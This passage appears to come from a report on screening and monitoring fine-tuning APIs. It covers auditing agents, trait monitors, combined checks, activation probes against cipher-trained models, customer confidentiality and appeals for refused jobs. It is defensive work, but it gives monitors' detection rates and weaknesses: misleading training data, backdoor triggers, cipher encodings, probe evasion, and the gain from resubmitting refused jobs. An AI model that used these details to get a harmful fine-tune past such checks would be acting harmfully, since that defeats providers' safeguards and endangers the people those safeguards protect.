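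An audit with only the data and questions cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the fine-tuning cost $120 on average. At that price, auditing all 100,000 jobs would cost about $100,000, or less than 1 per cent of the $12 million that customers would pay for training. But this version detected only 20.3 per cent of attacks, and the extra tools cost more. Detection also improved when another agent read ten such audits, investigated further and gave the final score. With no false alarms, this method detected 49.4 per cent of attacks, compared with 5.6 per cent for a single audit, but it cost more than ten times as much.

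Egler and colleagues suggest giving future agents tools for examining the model's internals, including model diffing. This might help most where the training data contains no clues. Their agent was worst at detecting the fine-tune on number sequences, but Diff Mining revealed a preference for cats that a model had acquired from such sequences. Text written to mislead the auditor would also be less likely to affect a diff. The researchers tried to distract the agent through the training data and failed, but they think a more skilled attacker might succeed.

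### Combining checks before human review

If the trait monitor and the agent make independent errors, requiring both to flag a fine-tune removes nearly all the false alarms. The agent would confirm 56.2 per cent of the 98 dangerous fine-tunes that the monitor flags, or about 55, and would wrongly confirm 1 per cent of the 1,998 harmless ones, or about 20.

| Rule for 100,000 jobs | Dangerous jobs flagged, out of 100 | Harmless jobs flagged | Correct flags (%) |
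|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 98 | 1,998 | 4.7 |
| Agent alone | 56 | 999 | 5.3 |
| Both must flag | 55 | 20 | 73 |
| Either may flag | 99 | 2,977 | 3.2 |

Requiring both flags before blocking a job lets 45 dangerous fine-tunes through, compared with two when the monitor's flag alone is enough. A provider might therefore block only the jobs with both flags and keep a closer watch on those that only the monitor flagged, which include about 43 dangerous jobs and nearly 2,000 harmless ones.

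The monitor's and the agent's errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because both could wrongly flag a harmless fine-tune that has lost some of its refusals. If the agent wrongly confirmed 20 per cent of the monitor's false alarms instead of 1 per cent, about 400 false alarms would remain after both checks, and only 12 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. A provider can measure this rate by running the agent on harmless fine-tunes that the monitor has already flagged.

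Checks that use different evidence are more likely to make different mistakes. For example, the agent can find a backdoor's trigger in the data, which the trait monitor does not use. The agent gave the backdoored model some of its highest risk scores. Combining two monitors that use similar activations on similar prompts would help much less.

The combined rule makes human review practical. If each review takes an hour, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to review every job the monitor flags, but only about two weeks to review the 75 jobs that both checks flag. The provider could also afford a control fine-tune for each of the 75, which would cost $9,000 in total at the average price Egler and colleagues paid.

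Human review of this kind is still a proposal. According to their published descriptions, the providers check fine-tunes automatically before release, and human reviewers mainly examine suspicious use afterwards.

### Monitoring after release

A hosted fine-tune stays under the provider's control, so the provider can still catch an attack that passed every earlier check. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) proposes a monitor for models that have learned to answer harmful requests in cipher. The monitor is a probe on the activations at the last token of a conversation. The model already computes these activations, so the probe needs very little extra compute.

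The researchers trained the probe on several harmless and harmful fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 70B together, so it would learn what harmful requests have in common across fine-tunes. It detected every harmful test request in the encodings it had trained on, and 96.8 to 99.5 per cent in three new ones. OpenAI's moderation model caught at most 0.2 per cent in any encoding. A separate language model did well on most encodings but caught only 46 per cent of harmful requests in one, even though its instructions warned it about encoded text.

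A probe trained only on plain text generalised poorly, but adding a single family of encodings to the training data helped greatly. The researchers did not test an attacker who knows about the probe and trains the fine-tune to evade it. They did find that many directions in the activations carry information about harmfulness. They removed the probe's direction, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this about 100 times with almost no loss of accuracy.

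A probe that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless requests would raise 1,000 false alarms per million such requests. But the provider can group the flags by fine-tune, and a model with many more flags than the others deserves an audit even if no single conversation is conclusive. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, which detects activity along the directions that fine-tuning added, could use the same traffic, since the provider has the weights of both the base model and the fine-tune.

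The monitoring that providers describe mostly covers content and patterns of use. Microsoft looks for recurring signs of abuse, first with algorithms and language models, then with human reviewers if necessary. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* also describes automated detection of activity that breaks AWS's terms. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lists safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and misalignment monitoring among the company's safeguards for model use.

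### Customers' confidentiality

Comparing models can expose what a customer trained on. A readout that recovers the subject of a fine-tune, or whole passages close to its training data, may contain trade secrets or medical records. An audit by an agent exposes more, because the agent reads the training examples directly.

Microsoft runs its safety evaluations in private workspaces in the customer's region and keeps only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". This protects customers, but a provider that deletes every measurement cannot learn from past jobs how much harmless fine-tunes usually change a model. To calibrate its screening, it would have to fine-tune its own reference models on public data. Storing a few numbers per job, such as the seven trait shifts, would reveal much less than storing the data, but would still go beyond Microsoft's stated practice.

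A provider might limit human reviewers' access to suspicious fine-tunes with rules like Microsoft's for reviewing traffic. Microsoft's reviewers can see a customer's prompts and answers only if the system has flagged them or they belong to a potentially abusive pattern. Reviewers work on secured computers and need a manager's approval for temporary access. Approved customers can opt out of human review and the storage it requires. Automated review may continue, and if it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review.

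AWS restricts access more tightly on some services. For customised Nova models, AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automatic classifiers with no human review and no storage of inputs or outputs. A provider with such a policy could still run a probe and count its flags, but nobody could read the conversations to check whether the flags were right.

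### Refused jobs and appeals

Customers already complain about unexplained refusals. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a clean training file as unsafe without explaining what triggered the block. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeated an earlier job with the same data and settings, and the new model failed tests the first had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update and suggested trying again in a day or two. These are individual complaints and do not show how common wrongful refusals are.

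OpenAI and Microsoft both tell customers which categories a model failed, and Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails its checks. Both advise customers to change the data or retrain. Neither company's account of its safety checks describes a formal appeal. For businesses with a legitimate need for restricted material, AWS says that some limits on using models are absolute, while others have an approval or exception process. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025), approved customers can adjust Nova's moderation in areas such as safety and security, but not its controls for protecting children and privacy.

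Checks on a model's internals would make it harder for a provider to explain why it refused a job. A customer can respond to an example of a harmful answer, but not to a shift of three standard deviations along a direction called "harmlessness". Before refusing a job, a provider should therefore try to get an example of the harmful behaviour from the fine-tune and check that the base model does not behave the same way. A customer who appeals could then dispute the example, explain the intended use or ask for a comparison with a control fine-tune.

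Detailed explanations also help attackers, who can change the data and resubmit. If the combined checks catch 55 per cent of dangerous jobs and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries three times has an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one model through. Counting refusals by account would make repeated attempts easier to spot, but it would not easily distinguish attackers from honest customers who follow the advice to revise their data and try again.
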